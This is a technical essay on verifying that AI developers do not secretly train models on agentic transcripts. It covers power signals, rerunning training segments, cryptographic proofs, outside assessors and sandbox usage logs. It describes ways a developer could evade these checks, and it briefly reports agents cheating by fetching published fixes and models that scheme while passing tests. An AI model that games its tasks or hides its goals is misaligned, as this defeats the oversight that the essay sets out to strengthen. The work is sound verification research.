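The visible difference between the episode pool and an evaluation is that the pool keeps receiving new weights. Reinforcement learning works best when the episodes come from a recent version of the model, so developers have a reason to update the pool's weights often. By default, RadixArk sends new weights to the pool after every training step. Zhu and colleagues let episodes lag at most one step behind the trainer.

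These deliveries are large compared with the other traffic. Qwen3-8B has roughly eight billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. Zhu and colleagues' usual batch is 64 episodes of at most 32,000 tokens. At four bytes for each token and four for its probability, the batch takes up at most about 16 megabytes, a thousandth of the size of the weights. Traffic into the episode pool would therefore be very light during an evaluation after the initial load, but would include a very large transfer at fairly regular intervals during training.

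The chips also pause, because the engines that generate episodes have to stop briefly to install each new set of weights, even in a system designed to keep them busy. In RadixArk's measurements, these updates took from about 2 seconds for a model with 30 billion weights to 58 seconds for one with 744 billion. In its largest demonstration, on 64 chips, the median training step lasted 263 seconds, so an inspector might see every engine in the pool stop together every four or five minutes. Tool calls also leave chips idle, but at different times in different episodes.

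The three detection studies did not test for this pattern, so its reliability is unknown, but it suggests a fairly simple rule. Scher and Thiergart proposed limiting the network connections of groups of chips so that they could not join a large distributed training run. In their example, 128 chips could communicate quickly with each other but only very slowly with anything outside. The outside connection could carry inference tokens but not gradients. The same limit would make it impractical to send whole models to the chips frequently. A developer could load a checkpoint under supervision, test it for as long as it liked, and then ask permission to load another.

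Developers have legitimate reasons to load new weights during an evaluation, such as testing successive checkpoints for autonomy, and some training systems set aside a separate group of chips for these tests. How often new weights arrive would distinguish many of these cases from training, because a developer who tests every hundredth training step delivers weights one-hundredth as often as one who generates training episodes at every step.

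Deliveries can also be small. LoRA sends only the adapter, a tiny fraction of the model, and RadixArk supports it for reinforcement learning. RadixArk also offers a method that sends only the bytes that changed since the last version, on the grounds that few change between consecutive steps. That method needs only storage that both pools can read, so the trainer need not be in the same building or on the same fast network. These ordinary time-saving choices would weaken the signal even if the developer had nothing to hide.

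A limit on incoming weights also would not keep transcripts from leaving. The connection is designed to carry the model's output tokens, and a batch of transcripts is not much bigger than a few photographs. The developer could still train a hidden copy of the model on those transcripts elsewhere, which is the problem of undeclared computing that Baker and colleagues described. Because the training stage needs so few chips, it would be easier to conceal than a pre-training run.

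### False alarms and permitted training

The opposite error, mistaking a test for training, is a particular concern when a regime requires so much testing. Kimpson and colleagues warn that bulk evaluation may show a training-like cycle because it repeats the same kind of computation and transfer in step across many chips. They demonstrated the general problem with simulated loads that were not training. In one, inference requests arrived in a regular rhythm, and all three of their decision rules labelled every recording as training. They suggest that inspectors keep a list of harmless rhythms for each facility, but a cheat who learned the list could imitate one.

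Agentic tests may also resemble training at the level of the chip. Each time a tool returns a result, the model has to process the new text before it can write anything. In one interval that Zhu and colleagues recorded, this processing accounted for about 97% of the tokens and 26% of the time. On one model of H100, Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 kinds of work other than training and found that 101 of them matched training in the ratio of calculation to memory traffic. Processing text with high-precision numbers matched it almost exactly. They concluded that a detector must use changes over time, as theirs does. Still, their inference runs did not include multi-user serving, and their list mentions no agentic episodes, so the detector's 3.06% false alarm rate may not carry over to agentic tests.

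Some tests compute gradients without changing the weights. For example, a red team with access to the weights may use gradients to search for an input that makes the model misbehave. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated a job that computed gradients but did not apply them, their rules labelled it as training in at least 97% of recordings. The rules also labelled as training a job that ran the whole update and discarded the result. Power readings cannot distinguish either job from training, so an inspector would need other evidence, such as re-running part of the declared job.

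Conversely, their facility meter can't find some kinds of training. They exclude runs that abandon synchronous iterations, in which all the chips finish one step before starting the next, and runs whose rhythm falls outside the band they search, from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second. Asynchronous reinforcement learning may not fall under the first exclusion, because the chips in the training pool may still keep in step while the episode pool runs ahead. The second exclusion could matter more, because an update that takes two or three minutes is far too slow for the band. Detection would then depend on whether the chips exchange data in a regular rhythm during the update. When the researchers simulated a run whose chips drifted out of step, their three rules caught it in 47%, 59% and 100% of recordings.

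If a perfect detector finds a weight update at a site where the developer has declared that it does no training, that proves a violation, which is a good argument for keeping agentic tests at such sites. The same finding proves much less at a site that trains tools. A tool-only regime would let a developer train a model to translate or to answer questions about chemistry, and the chips would compute gradients over tokens in that training just as they would in training on transcripts of the leap-year bug.

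Regular deliveries of new weights would suggest that the model is learning from its own attempts. But the weights would arrive just as regularly if a developer were using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems that the model answers in one go, without tools or an environment. Pauses in the episode pool while tools run might, in principle, help to distinguish agentic training from this kind of training. An inspector who saw both the pauses and the deliveries would have some reason to suspect agentic training, though a developer could also produce both by running a declared test on the same chips as a permitted training run.

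## Checking what the declared training runs learned from

At a site allowed to train tools, a weight update alone does not prove a violation, so an inspector has to find out what text went into each batch.

Training records are a good place to look because a tool-only regime forbids computing weight updates from agentic transcripts, and the batch behind an update either contains such transcripts or does not. An inspector who checks these records can ignore agentic tests, however many the developer runs. A small LoRA run that a power meter misses still needs batches. Records also last longer than signals from a chip. If a developer runs a test in January and trains on its transcripts in March, the transcripts will be in March's batches.

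An inspector would learn less by studying only the finished model. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes how an auditor might tell whether a developer used a particular prompt in reinforcement learning, by comparing the released model's token scores with those of an earlier checkpoint. Prompts that the earlier model already handled well leave only faint traces, because there was little left to learn. Benchmarks can also miss tampering. In *OVIG* (2026), Su, Yao and colleagues altered short stretches of two training runs, one for an image classifier and one for a language model, to change each model's answers on ten chosen examples. All the changes worked, yet the classifier's accuracy fell by only 0.08 percentage points and the language model's rose by 0.02. Agentic training is meant to change a model much more broadly, and tests are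 better at finding broad changes, but they cannot show whether the model learned its skill from forbidden transcripts or from permitted text.

### Rerunning part of a training run

An inspector can check a declared training run by re-execution, which means running part of the computation again to see whether it gives the declared result. This works because training is arithmetic, so the same starting weights, batches and settings should give the same new weights, apart from rounding. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) explains that an inspector cannot instead train a second model and compare the two, because honest runs with different random starting weights end with different weights. Re-running a short stretch from a saved checkpoint avoids this problem because both runs start from the same weights.

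Suppose a developer declares that it trained a translation tool with 100,000 weight updates. The check would go as follows:

1. The developer divides the run into 2,000 segments of 50 updates. For each segment it saves the batches, the checkpoints at the start and end, and the state of the optimizer, which often keeps running averages from earlier updates.
2. The developer computes a hash of each file, a short code that nobody can feasibly reproduce with a different file. It combines the hashes into one and sends that to the inspector. From then on it cannot change the record without being caught.
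3. The inspector picks segments at random.
4. For each one, the developer hands over the files, and the inspector checks them against the hashes.
5. The inspector loads the starting checkpoint, applies the 50 updates and compares the result with the ending checkpoint.
6. The inspector reads the batches to see whether the regime permits them.

A developer that has secretly used bug-fixing transcripts must either leave them in the record, where an inspector can find them, or replace them with harmless translations, so that rerunning the training produces the wrong weights. Reading the record takes much less compute than rerunning the training, so an inspector could scan every batch with a program and rerun only a sample.

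Nguyen and colleagues identify two gaps that an inspector would need to close. First, the developer could submit records from a clean run alongside a different model. The inspector can rule this out without rerunning any training by comparing hashes to confirm that each segment starts from the weights the previous one ended with, and that the last segment ends with the model the developer ships. Second, if the inspector reveals during training which segments it will check, the developer will know when the last of them has passed and can train however it likes afterwards.

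### From proof-of-learning to whole language models

Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021. As Nguyen and colleagues summarise it, the trainer logs its checkpoints and the data it used between them, and a verifier reruns part of the log. Other researchers later constructed false logs that passed this check with less computing than honest training. Yonadav Shavit applied rerunning to rules on large training runs in 2023, and Scher and Thiergart drew on both proposals when they considered international agreements. In their version, a data-centre operator reports enough about a job for a mutually trusted data centre to repeat it, which confirms how the operator used its chip time.

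Also in 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a test that takes less compute. It uses the tendency of language models to fit their most recent training data unusually well for a while. Liu and Sharma argue in *Training Witnesses* (2026) that traces of the declared data cannot show that the developer added nothing else, and the test did not reliably detect additions in their experiments. Agentic transcripts secretly added to a translation run would be one such addition.

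Su and colleagues designed OVIG for a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model and wants to check that the company did the work honestly. A committee reruns random segments of the training. The researchers tried four kinds of cheating on language, image-classification and image-generation models: dropping a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing with less precision than promised, and slightly altering the input. The check caught every instance in the segments it examined. Altering the input is the most similar of the four to training on forbidden data. On the language model Qwen3-4B, with the committee checking one update at a time, replacing a single token produced differences averaging about 700 times the tolerance. Replacing translations with bug-fixing transcripts should be much easier to detect.

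Su and colleagues calculated that checking and record-keeping added 14.3% to the cost of computing when a committee of five reran 5% of a million updates in long segments. However, this run trained only about 25 million of the model's four billion weights.

Liu and Sharma worked with whole language models of up to two billion weights. Their system records a fingerprint of the weights after every update and reruns about 1% of the updates during training. It added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use on the larger models, which they trained across two chips. It detected almost every attempt to insert, remove or swap data in amounts large enough for a poisoning attack, in which someone plants bad examples to corrupt a model.

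An inspector can also use their record to check whether a developer used a particular piece of data. For example, a regulator that holds the transcripts of a declared agentic test could search the developer's training record for them. The search looks for matching hashes, so a developer could probably defeat it by rewording the transcripts. The fingerprinting also runs on the developer's own machines, so Liu and Sharma have to assume that the developer cannot forge or alter the sealed program that signs the results.

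### How many segments to rerun

Suppose a share *f* of the segments used forbidden data and the developer has falsified the record of each one. A randomly chosen segment is clean with probability 1 − *f*, so *k* segments are all clean with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If *f* is 1% and the inspector reruns 300 segments, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. In a run of 30,000 segments, 300 would be 1% of the work, and the chance would be about the same in a run ten times as long.

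Nguyen and colleagues tested this calculation on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. They simulated cheating by skipping the last 10%, 30% or 50% of the training and filling in the record with copies of the last real checkpoint. With ten segments checked, the formula predicts that at most 35%, 3% and 0.1% of such runs would pass, respectively. The actual pass rates were 31–49%, 2–4% and zero, depending on the type of network. The highest rate, 22 of 45 runs, was mostly due to chance, because in 21 of those 22 the draw had missed every false segment.

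Rerunning a sample of segments also caught every run with corrupted training data, but the corruption affected every segment, so any sample would have included it. The researchers did not test data from outside the approved set, though they expect it to fail the rerun as well. A separate detector that used only statistics from the run could not reliably detect skipped training. It ranked a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. An inspector who accepts the developer's training statistics without the checkpoints could be fooled by a fabricated run in the same way.

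The formula is less reassuring when a small amount of training is enough to improve a model. Du and colleagues needed only 126 updates to make a model noticeably better at fixing bugs. A developer could hide that many in three of the translation tool's 2,000 segments. Rerunning 300 segments would then have only a 39% chance of catching the developer, and the inspector would need to rerun about 63% of the whole run to reach 95%. Drawing segments in proportion to the chip time they took would improve the odds, because a batch of long episodes takes much more computation than a batch of sentences, but the inspector would need to measure that time independently.

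### When an honest rerun does not match

Computers round after each addition, and different chips add numbers in different orders, so an honest rerun usually differs slightly from the original. The inspector therefore needs a tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues measure the error of a segment as

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

where w is the starting weights, w′ the ending weights that the developer declared, and ŵ the result of the rerun. An error of 0 means a perfect match, and an error of 1 means that the declared result is off by as much as the weights moved in the whole segment. They set the tolerance by rerunning parts of an honest run of their own. For one type of image network, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 because the chips' results varied so much. One segment that a cheat had only partly computed passed with an error of 0.58.

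Su and colleagues found that measuring the distance between weights becomes unsafe when segments are long. They simulated a cheat who knew the check and nudged each update towards a chosen wrong answer as far as the tolerance allowed. On Qwen3-4B, this attack never succeeded when the inspector checked every update separately, but always succeeded with segments of 2,000 updates. In their own check, the committee computes the gradient at both the declared and the rerun endpoint, using the same batch, and compares the whole spread of differences with the spread in honest reruns on ten models of chip. This stopped the attack at every segment length they tried. Recording how every calculation was rounded would instead make the rerun exact, but they estimate that this would require over a thousand times as much storage as their method.

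A large sample also produces more false alarms. If each segment from an honest developer fails 0.1% of the time, about 26% of honest developers will fail at least one of 300 checks. Su and colleagues observed failure rates of up to 0.1% for some changes of settings and 1.1% when they calibrated the check on one dataset and used it on another. Before accusing anyone, an inspector should probably rerun a failed segment on the same kind of chip that the developer used.

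### Reinforcement learning produces its own data

In OVIG, the customer publishes the dataset and the order of the batches before training begins. This is impossible in reinforcement learning, because the batch for update 500 consists of graded attempts by the model from around update 499. The developer can only commit to each batch as the run produces it. Rerunning an update then shows that its transcripts and rewards led to the resulting weights, but not where the transcripts and rewards came from.

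A developer could declare reinforcement learning on mathematics problems that the model answers in one go, which a tool-only regime might permit, but actually train on bug-fixing episodes. To disguise them, it could remove the markers around the tool calls and file each episode as one long answer. Every update would still rerun correctly. A person reading the batch would probably be suspicious of error messages in a supposed proof, but a program that scans for tool calls might find nothing.

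Prime Intellect has developed checks that would help here. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe how the company trained a model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning, using computers that strangers contributed to generate the episodes. A contributor might save money by running a smaller model or choosing easy problems, so the company checked their work:

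- *The model.* Each contributor hashes the model's internal activations every 32 tokens. A validator runs the finished text through the declared checkpoint and compares the activations. This is up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the validator does not have to produce one token at a time.
- *The text.* The validator looks at how probable each token was under the declared checkpoint. If a different model wrote the text, an unusual number of tokens will have had a probability near zero.
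- *The tasks.* A formula based on the contributor's address and the training step determines which problems it receives, and the validator recomputes the choice.
- *The rewards.* The validator checks that every score falls within the allowed range.

Generating the hashes slowed the contributors by only about 1%. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a similar check on activations, with tolerances that allow for different hardware. In the disguised mathematics run, the check on the text would probably expose the developer, because the error messages came from a computer and the model would have assigned many of their tokens low probability.

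Prime Intellect trusted the trainer and suspected the contributors, but under a tool-only regime the trainer is the suspect. Because the trainer controls the checkpoint, the task list and the grader, the inspector would have to supply the random seed for choosing tasks and check the declared checkpoint against the training record. The inspector would also have to rerun the grader, since a false score can easily fall within the allowed range. Rerunning it is straightforward when a program decides whether an answer is correct. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the language model Mellum 2 used only prompts with program-checked answers in reinforcement learning, so that noise from a separate reward model could not distort training. A developer that uses a reward model would have to commit to that model's weights too. Mellum 2 also went through two separate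 reinforcement learning runs, each from its own fine-tuned checkpoint, so an inspector would have to follow both branches of the record.

If the regime allows some tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, the inspector has another problem, because running the model again does not reproduce what a tool returned. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) replayed the recorded actions of small trained networks in two toy control tasks and confirmed that the environment responded as logged. Liu warns that such a replay cannot recover the gradients or show that whoever made the record was honest. Web pages also change, so an inspector may be unable to repeat a search.

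An environment could cryptographically sign every tool result and score. This would stop a developer from inventing them later, provided that somebody other than the developer held the signing key. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) study the related problem of verifying a computation that relies on outside answers without revealing confidential data. They prove that no method works for all such computations, but that one does if the outside source signs each answer.

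### Protecting the developer's secrets

Re-execution requires access to a developer's weights, data and training code, which are among its most valuable assets. Su and colleagues' method gives no privacy during an audit. Scher and Thiergart would prefer the trusted data centre to report only whether a declared job was correct. They still expect practical security problems, because governments may come to guard this information as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes rerunning random samples in rooms with no outside network connection.

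The same proposal includes zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback. These let a developer prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system in which the developer proves that each update followed the declared procedure and used only data that a published policy allows. The proof fails if the developer swaps in a forbidden sample, and the inspector never sees the samples. The policy has to be precise enough for a program to apply. A list of approved documents would meet that requirement, but reinforcement learning continually produces new text, so a tool-only regime would need a definition of an agentic transcript that a program can apply.

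The main obstacle is the amount of computation the proofs require. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove one update of a network with ten million weights, and large language models have thousands of times as many. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies small adapters as the natural starting point, because the rest of the model does not change. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, are more optimistic about large runs, though they say current rules on training rely on self-reporting.

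According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), these proofs can hide the data and the model but generally not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret itself.

### Bringing in outside assessors

A rerun connects a batch to an update, but someone still has to judge what is in the batch. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for scheming, argues in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that independent assessors should examine how developers train their models. Apollo uses "scheming" to mean pursuing harmful goals while hiding them from the developer. A model that schemed competently, and whose reasoning people could not follow, would pass tests of its final version. Apollo thinks an earlier stage of training would probably reveal more, though it is very uncertain. It adds that developers have little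 commercial reason to look for hidden scheming, and that outsiders have no good reason to trust a developer's assurance that it found none.

Apollo proposes three kinds of assessment:

- *Checkpoint evaluations.* The assessor tests models saved at intermediate points, either directly or by sending the developer a set of tests to run.
- *Data inspections.* The assessor examines fine-tuning datasets, reinforcement learning environments and reward models, and then the episodes themselves.
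- *Process reviews.* The developer documents each time it changed course during training, what it had seen and what it did in response.

Data inspections come closest to what a tool-only regime needs, and inspectors under that regime would have an easier question to answer. Judging whether thousands of episodes reward a model for scheming takes expertise that Apollo admits is still immature, but a competent engineer can usually recognize a bug-fixing episode just by looking at it.

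Apollo's suggestion for a first trial would also help detect the small violations that random sampling tends to miss. The assessor and the developer would jointly pick two checkpoints that are close together but behave differently, and the developer would share only the data used between them. In a tool-only regime, the inspector could run agentic tests on a series of the translation tool's checkpoints. If the scores jumped between two checkpoints, the inspector would rerun the training segments between them first. A process review could reveal selection that doesn't appear in any batch, such as the developer repeatedly keeping whichever version did best on agentic tests.

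The most serious objection Apollo anticipates is about secrecy. Apollo says a developer can protect data that is valuable only in bulk by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much leaves. But an assessor can't unlearn a secret that fits in a few sentences, such as a training method, so the usual protection is a confidentiality agreement. The assessor could also send instructions for a model to grade the episodes, and the developer would return only the scores, though Apollo expects that improving the instructions would require seeing some of the raw data.

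Developers will also hesitate to give assessors access without a proven method, but assessors cannot develop one without access, so Apollo would start with small samples and old training runs. It is more confident that assessments need not delay a release, because they can run alongside training. Apollo intends to do these assessments itself, so it has a stake in the idea.

The proposal does not explain how an assessor would know that the datasets and episodes they are shown are the ones that changed the weights. This gap matters more for enforcement than for voluntary cooperation. Re-execution could provide that evidence, leaving the assessor to make the judgements that re-execution cannot.

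### Runs that nobody declared

This approach covers only the runs a developer declares. If the developer secretly trained a copy of its model on agentic transcripts elsewhere, rerunning all 2,000 segments of the translation tool's training run would not reveal it.

Baker and colleagues would therefore have inspectors rerun samples of the declared jobs, estimate from power meters how much work the data centre's chips had done, and check that the declared jobs add up to that total. This would not cover chips outside the known data centres. They also list as an unsolved research problem how to detect code and data deliberately designed to pass a partial rerun.

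A regulator could also require every model on the market to match the last checkpoint of a declared run. That would stop the developer from openly selling the secretly trained copy, though not from using it in-house.

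## Reading the environment's own usage logs

A developer that secretly trains a copy of its model can omit the run from every record it hands over, but in reinforcement learning the copy still has to attempt its tasks in some environment. That environment's operator can record every episode without access to the developer's chips, weights or data.

The log of an environment that serves many developers over a network would cover more than a power meter in one building or the records of one declared run, because it would include episodes by undeclared models. It would also contain only agentic work. Most permitted training, such as training a translation tool, would never appear in the log because it doesn't involve opening a sandbox and running commands.

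Some developers already keep such records. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 120 billion weights to work as a team of up to nine agents in 147 environments. The environments share a web interface that tracks each session, and software outside the sandbox logs every tool call. Every one to three days during training, the developers audited 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for cheating. Each session had one record of its tool results, rewards, errors and the reason it ended, which was enough detail to catch agents that cheated. In one audit, agents had fetched the original repository or the published fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions on a set of software tasks. An inspector could search the same kind of record for signs of training.

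But the inspector would have to get the log from whoever hosts the environment, and developers often host their own. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (*Tmax*, 2026) trained small open models to work through a computer's command line. They trained in sandboxes they built on a computing cluster, and ran some of their published tests on Daytona, a commercial sandbox service. They estimated that one training run on Daytona would have cost about $3,150. Daytona's logs would have shown an inspector only the tests. A regime would have to require logs from every host, or limit who may host environments.

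### What the log would have to contain

The table lists the fields an inspector would want, and who can observe each one directly.

| Field | What an inspector could learn from it | Who observes it |
|---|---|---|
| Task and its version | Whether the developer worked through a fixed list or drew on a large pool, and whether earlier scores affected the choice of later tasks | Operator of the environment |
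| Time of each command | How fast episodes arrived, and whether they all paused together | Operator |
| Number of attempts at each task | Whether the developer repeated tasks more than a reliable score requires | Operator |
| Harness fingerprint | Whether the developer was changing the program around the model | Whoever runs the harness |
| Checkpoint fingerprint | Whether the weights changed between episodes or during one | Developer |
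| Exact tokens and their probabilities, and whether anyone stored them | Whether the transcript is ready for the usual reinforcement learning methods | Developer |
| Destination of the transcript and score | Which systems received them from the environment | Operator, for its own copies only |

An independent operator can record the tasks, times and attempts without the developer's help. But the model usually runs on the developer's machines, and the environment receives only its commands, so the operator must either trust what the developer reports about the weights and stored tokens or find a way to test it.

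In *Train What You Deploy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models inside KCoder, a working coding agent, using an intermediary program like Du and colleagues' proxy. Each session has an identifier that also serves as the agent's password for calling the model. The intermediary stores the exact tokens, their probabilities and the reason each reply ended under that identifier. An environment that logged the same identifier could match its own record of an episode to the model's. The intermediary also rejects requests that lack a label for the agent that sent them. An environment could similarly refuse to start a session without a checkpoint fingerprint.

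A harness fingerprint is easier to produce. *CoTrace* (2026), which alternated between improving a harness and improving a model, gave each transcript a hash of its prompt template, tools and processing steps. Such a hash could reveal training directly in some systems. For example, KCoder has a training mode that turns off background work, such as summarising a long conversation, because the extra model calls would contaminate the training data. Someone evaluating the product as customers use it would want those features on, although a tester might turn them off for a cleaner experiment.

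### Counting episodes

The simplest use of the log is to count. Li and colleagues took their tasks from a corpus of 14,601 terminal environments that grew out of Ivison and colleagues' project. They set 100 tasks aside as a frozen test set and found 6.9% of the corpus unusable, mostly because environments failed the check on their own starting state, which left roughly 13,500 tasks for training. They trained two models, each with two versions of the update rule, for 350 steps.

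Each evaluation gave a final checkpoint one attempt at each of the 100 tasks, or 100 episodes. Li and colleagues report 350 training steps but no batch size, so their settings give only a minimum number of training episodes. Their method compares attempts at the same task, so each step needs at least two attempts, or 700 episodes over the run. A realistic figure is far higher. Ivison and colleagues used 8 tasks per step and 32 attempts at each, or 256 episodes per step. At that rate, 350 steps would take 89,600 episodes, about 900 times as many as one evaluation.

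Ivison and colleagues usually trained for 500 steps, which uses 128,000 episodes, but the environment would have run at least 213,000. Their trainer discards any group of attempts that all get the same score and draws another task to fill the batch, and about 40% of their tasks produced only failures.

These figures suggest that a simple limit on volume would work, but some tests need many more episodes than Li and colleagues used. They put the standard error of their scores at about 4.8 percentage points, which is larger than the 3-point difference they were trying to measure. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes. At a success rate of 40%, reducing it to one point would take

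n = 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.01² = 2,400 episodes

Ivison and colleagues ran a larger test to compare the difficulty of six sets of training tasks. They had Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a commercial Google model, attempt 250 tasks from each set eight times, for a total of 12,000 episodes. They could not have been training the model because they had no access to its weights.

Screening tasks takes even more episodes. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, an overview of how researchers generate environments, describes how the makers of one task set, Endless Terminals, had a leading model attempt every candidate task 16 times. They kept the roughly half that it solved at least once. The finished set has about 2,400 tasks, so the screening probably took around 77,000 episodes. This screening was preparation for training, but it didn't change any model's weights.

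At the other end, reinforcement learning can work with few episodes. *CoTrace* trained models in stages of 2,304 episodes on 100 tasks. Its smaller model, with 4 billion weights, solved 67 of 102 held-out tasks before training and 79 after three stages. The researchers rejected every change to the harness during that run, so the whole gain came from weight updates. The gain probably overstates what the model learned, because they kept an update only if it improved the score on those same 102 tasks, and repeated tests of one model varied by about two tasks. A larger model gained 12 tasks from combined changes to its weights and harness. But on a different benchmark with the original harness, it solved only about one more task with its new weights than with its old ones. Still, a developer that wanted better scores on a known kind of task could get them with a few thousand episodes.

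| Work | Purpose | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, one evaluation | Test | 100 |
| *CoTrace*, one stage | Reinforcement learning | 2,304 |
| The same evaluation with a one-point error | Test | About 2,400 (calculated) |
| *CoTrace*, three stages | Reinforcement learning | 6,912 |
| Ivison and colleagues, comparison of task sets | Test | 12,000 |
| Endless Terminals, screening | Choosing training tasks | About 77,000 (estimated) |
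| Li and colleagues, one training run | Reinforcement learning | About 89,600 (estimated) |
| Ivison and colleagues, one training run | Reinforcement learning | At least 128,000 |
| Zarov and colleagues, one training run | Reinforcement learning | 640,000 to 2.9 million |

Zarov and colleagues' range comes from running 200 steps with 16 attempts at each task, starting with 200 tasks per step and rising to as many as 900. They report 101,000 attempts in the last seven steps, or about 14,400 per step. At that pace, the 30,000 failure-free attempts that a strict safety test might need would take just over two steps. An inspector could reasonably demand an explanation for a million attempts, but any limit low enough to flag the *CoTrace* runs would also flag careful tests.

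The number of different tasks doesn't reliably distinguish evaluation from training either. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* notes that benchmarks usually contain a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, far too few for typical reinforcement learning. But each stage of the *CoTrace* training used 100 tasks, as many as Li and colleagues' test set. A developer could also split one stage among 23 accounts, each with about 100 episodes, and each account would appear to have run one small benchmark.

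The order of the tasks is more useful. A tester normally fixes the list in advance, but training programs often choose tasks based on earlier scores. Zarov and colleagues' software favours tasks where attempts had mixed results. An operator that logs scores could check whether they predict which tasks come next. This pattern would not prove training, because the *CoTrace* researchers also retired solved tasks while they kept the weights fixed and searched for a better harness.

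### Checkpoints that keep changing

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights between batches, while a test of one model keeps them fixed throughout. If the log included a reliable checkpoint fingerprint, all 77,000 screening episodes for Endless Terminals would have the same fingerprint. Li and colleagues update the weights after every step, so each of their training runs would produce about 350 different fingerprints.

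A log with fingerprints of both the harness and the weights would also separate harness search from reinforcement learning, even though both raise the agent's score. *CoTrace* tried up to ten new harness versions per search round with the weights fixed. During reinforcement learning, it kept the harness fixed and changed the weights.

This sign is present even when an inspector would see no new weights being delivered. In Zarov and colleagues' system, the same chips alternate between generating episodes and training, using a single copy of the weights, so no delivery is needed. The episodes still come from a changing model, and the environment still handles them.

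Their system would also leave two unusual traces in the environment's log. The chips generate no text while they train, so sessions across the environments would stop issuing commands at about the same time, though a queue or a fault on the model's server could have the same effect. Unfinished episodes then resume with the updated weights. Some of these episodes last for hours, so the early and late commands in one episode can come from different checkpoints. A tester would have no reason to switch checkpoints mid-episode, because the score would not belong to any one model, so a fingerprint that changes partway through an episode would be strong evidence of training.

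Several checkpoints running the same tasks are weaker evidence of training, because developers often test a model as it trains. Ivison and colleagues tested theirs every 100 steps, or five times in a normal run. *T1* (2026) trained a larger terminal agent on the corpus that Li and colleagues used, and repeated tests showed the best result at step 110. A tool-only regime would also require tests of this kind.

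Such a series can resemble training in volume. Ivison and colleagues ran every test three times, so Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks, produces up to 267 episodes per checkpoint, compared with 256 for each step of training. But the episodes are arranged differently. In the tests, every checkpoint attempts the same full list of tasks, three times each. In training, each version of the model attempts 8 tasks 32 times each, and the next version gets other tasks. Another 99 updates separate each tested checkpoint from the next.

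A developer could make its training look like the tests by running only three attempts per task. Training would still be possible, but it would waste many episodes. At a 25% success rate, all three attempts get the same score about 44% of the time (0.75³ + 0.25³), and those attempts teach the model nothing. With 32 attempts, this happens for about one task in 10,000.

A better check compares the fingerprints with the developer's training records. If a developer tests five checkpoints of a translation tool, each should match a checkpoint from the declared run, and re-executing the run can confirm that training on translations produced the changes between them. If the fingerprints in the environment's log change and no declared run accounts for it, the developer needs to explain why. This check would catch a developer that trained a copy elsewhere and brought successive versions back to the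 same environment.

It would not catch a developer that trained in a few large steps. The *CoTrace* researchers also fine-tuned a model on only 30 to 50 successful transcripts at a time. This produced five candidate models, and the two they kept added six solved tasks between them. Each candidate attempted the same 102 test tasks. In a log, these tests would look much like Ivison and colleagues' five routine tests, and the fine-tuning would not appear at all because it used stored transcripts.

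### Tying an episode to particular weights

A hash of a weights file does not prove that those weights produced a given episode, because a developer could submit the hash of its declared checkpoint and run a different one. Output fingerprints are harder to fake because they come from the computation that produced the text.

*TOPLOC* (2025) describes a fingerprint of the kind that Prime Intellect used to check its contributors' work. It uses activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes when choosing each token. At every 32nd token, the machine running the model saves the 128 largest activations, encoded in the coefficients of a polynomial. The verifier runs the claimed checkpoint itself, then checks whether the same activations are the largest and how far their values differ from the saved ones.

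These fingerprints are small enough to log. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model tested in *TOPLOC*, has 4,096 activations per token in its last layer, so saving all of them for 32 tokens would take 131,072 numbers, while the fingerprint takes 128. Ivison and colleagues cap an episode at 65,536 tokens, so each episode would need at most 2,048 fingerprints, or about half a megabyte at two bytes per number. The fingerprints for a training run of 89,600 episodes would take up less than 50 gigabytes.

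*DiFR* (2025) treats the check as a statistical test. The developer declares a specification that includes the weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and random seed. The verifier reruns the model over each prompt and output and measures how far the recorded output departs from the rerun's predictions. The null hypothesis is that harmless rounding explains every discrepancy, and the alternative is that the developer departed from the specification, for example by using other weights. Knowing the seed makes the test much more sensitive because the verifier can predict which token the model should have picked, rather than only judge whether the choice was plausible.

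Both methods have to tolerate rounding differences, and consecutive checkpoints may differ by less than that tolerance. Li and colleagues found discrepancies of about 1–2% between the probabilities that the model's server recorded and those that the trainer calculated for the same tokens. One small update might shift most probabilities by less, so a verifier might be unable to tell step 100 from step 101. An inspector doesn't need that much precision to recognise training, because checkpoints 50 or 100 updates apart should be much easier to separate. But a fingerprint that changes partway through an episode would be convincing only if the two versions differed by more than the rounding differences.

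The verifier also needs the claimed checkpoint, which the developer will want to protect. As with re-execution, an inspector could check a random sample of episodes in a secure facility. An operator without the weights could make a cruder check by requesting a fingerprint of the opening prompt each time a developer attempts the same task and comparing them. Because the prompt is the same each time, the fingerprints should match closely unless the weights or settings have changed. But the developer's machine produces the fingerprints, so a dishonest developer could resend an old one.

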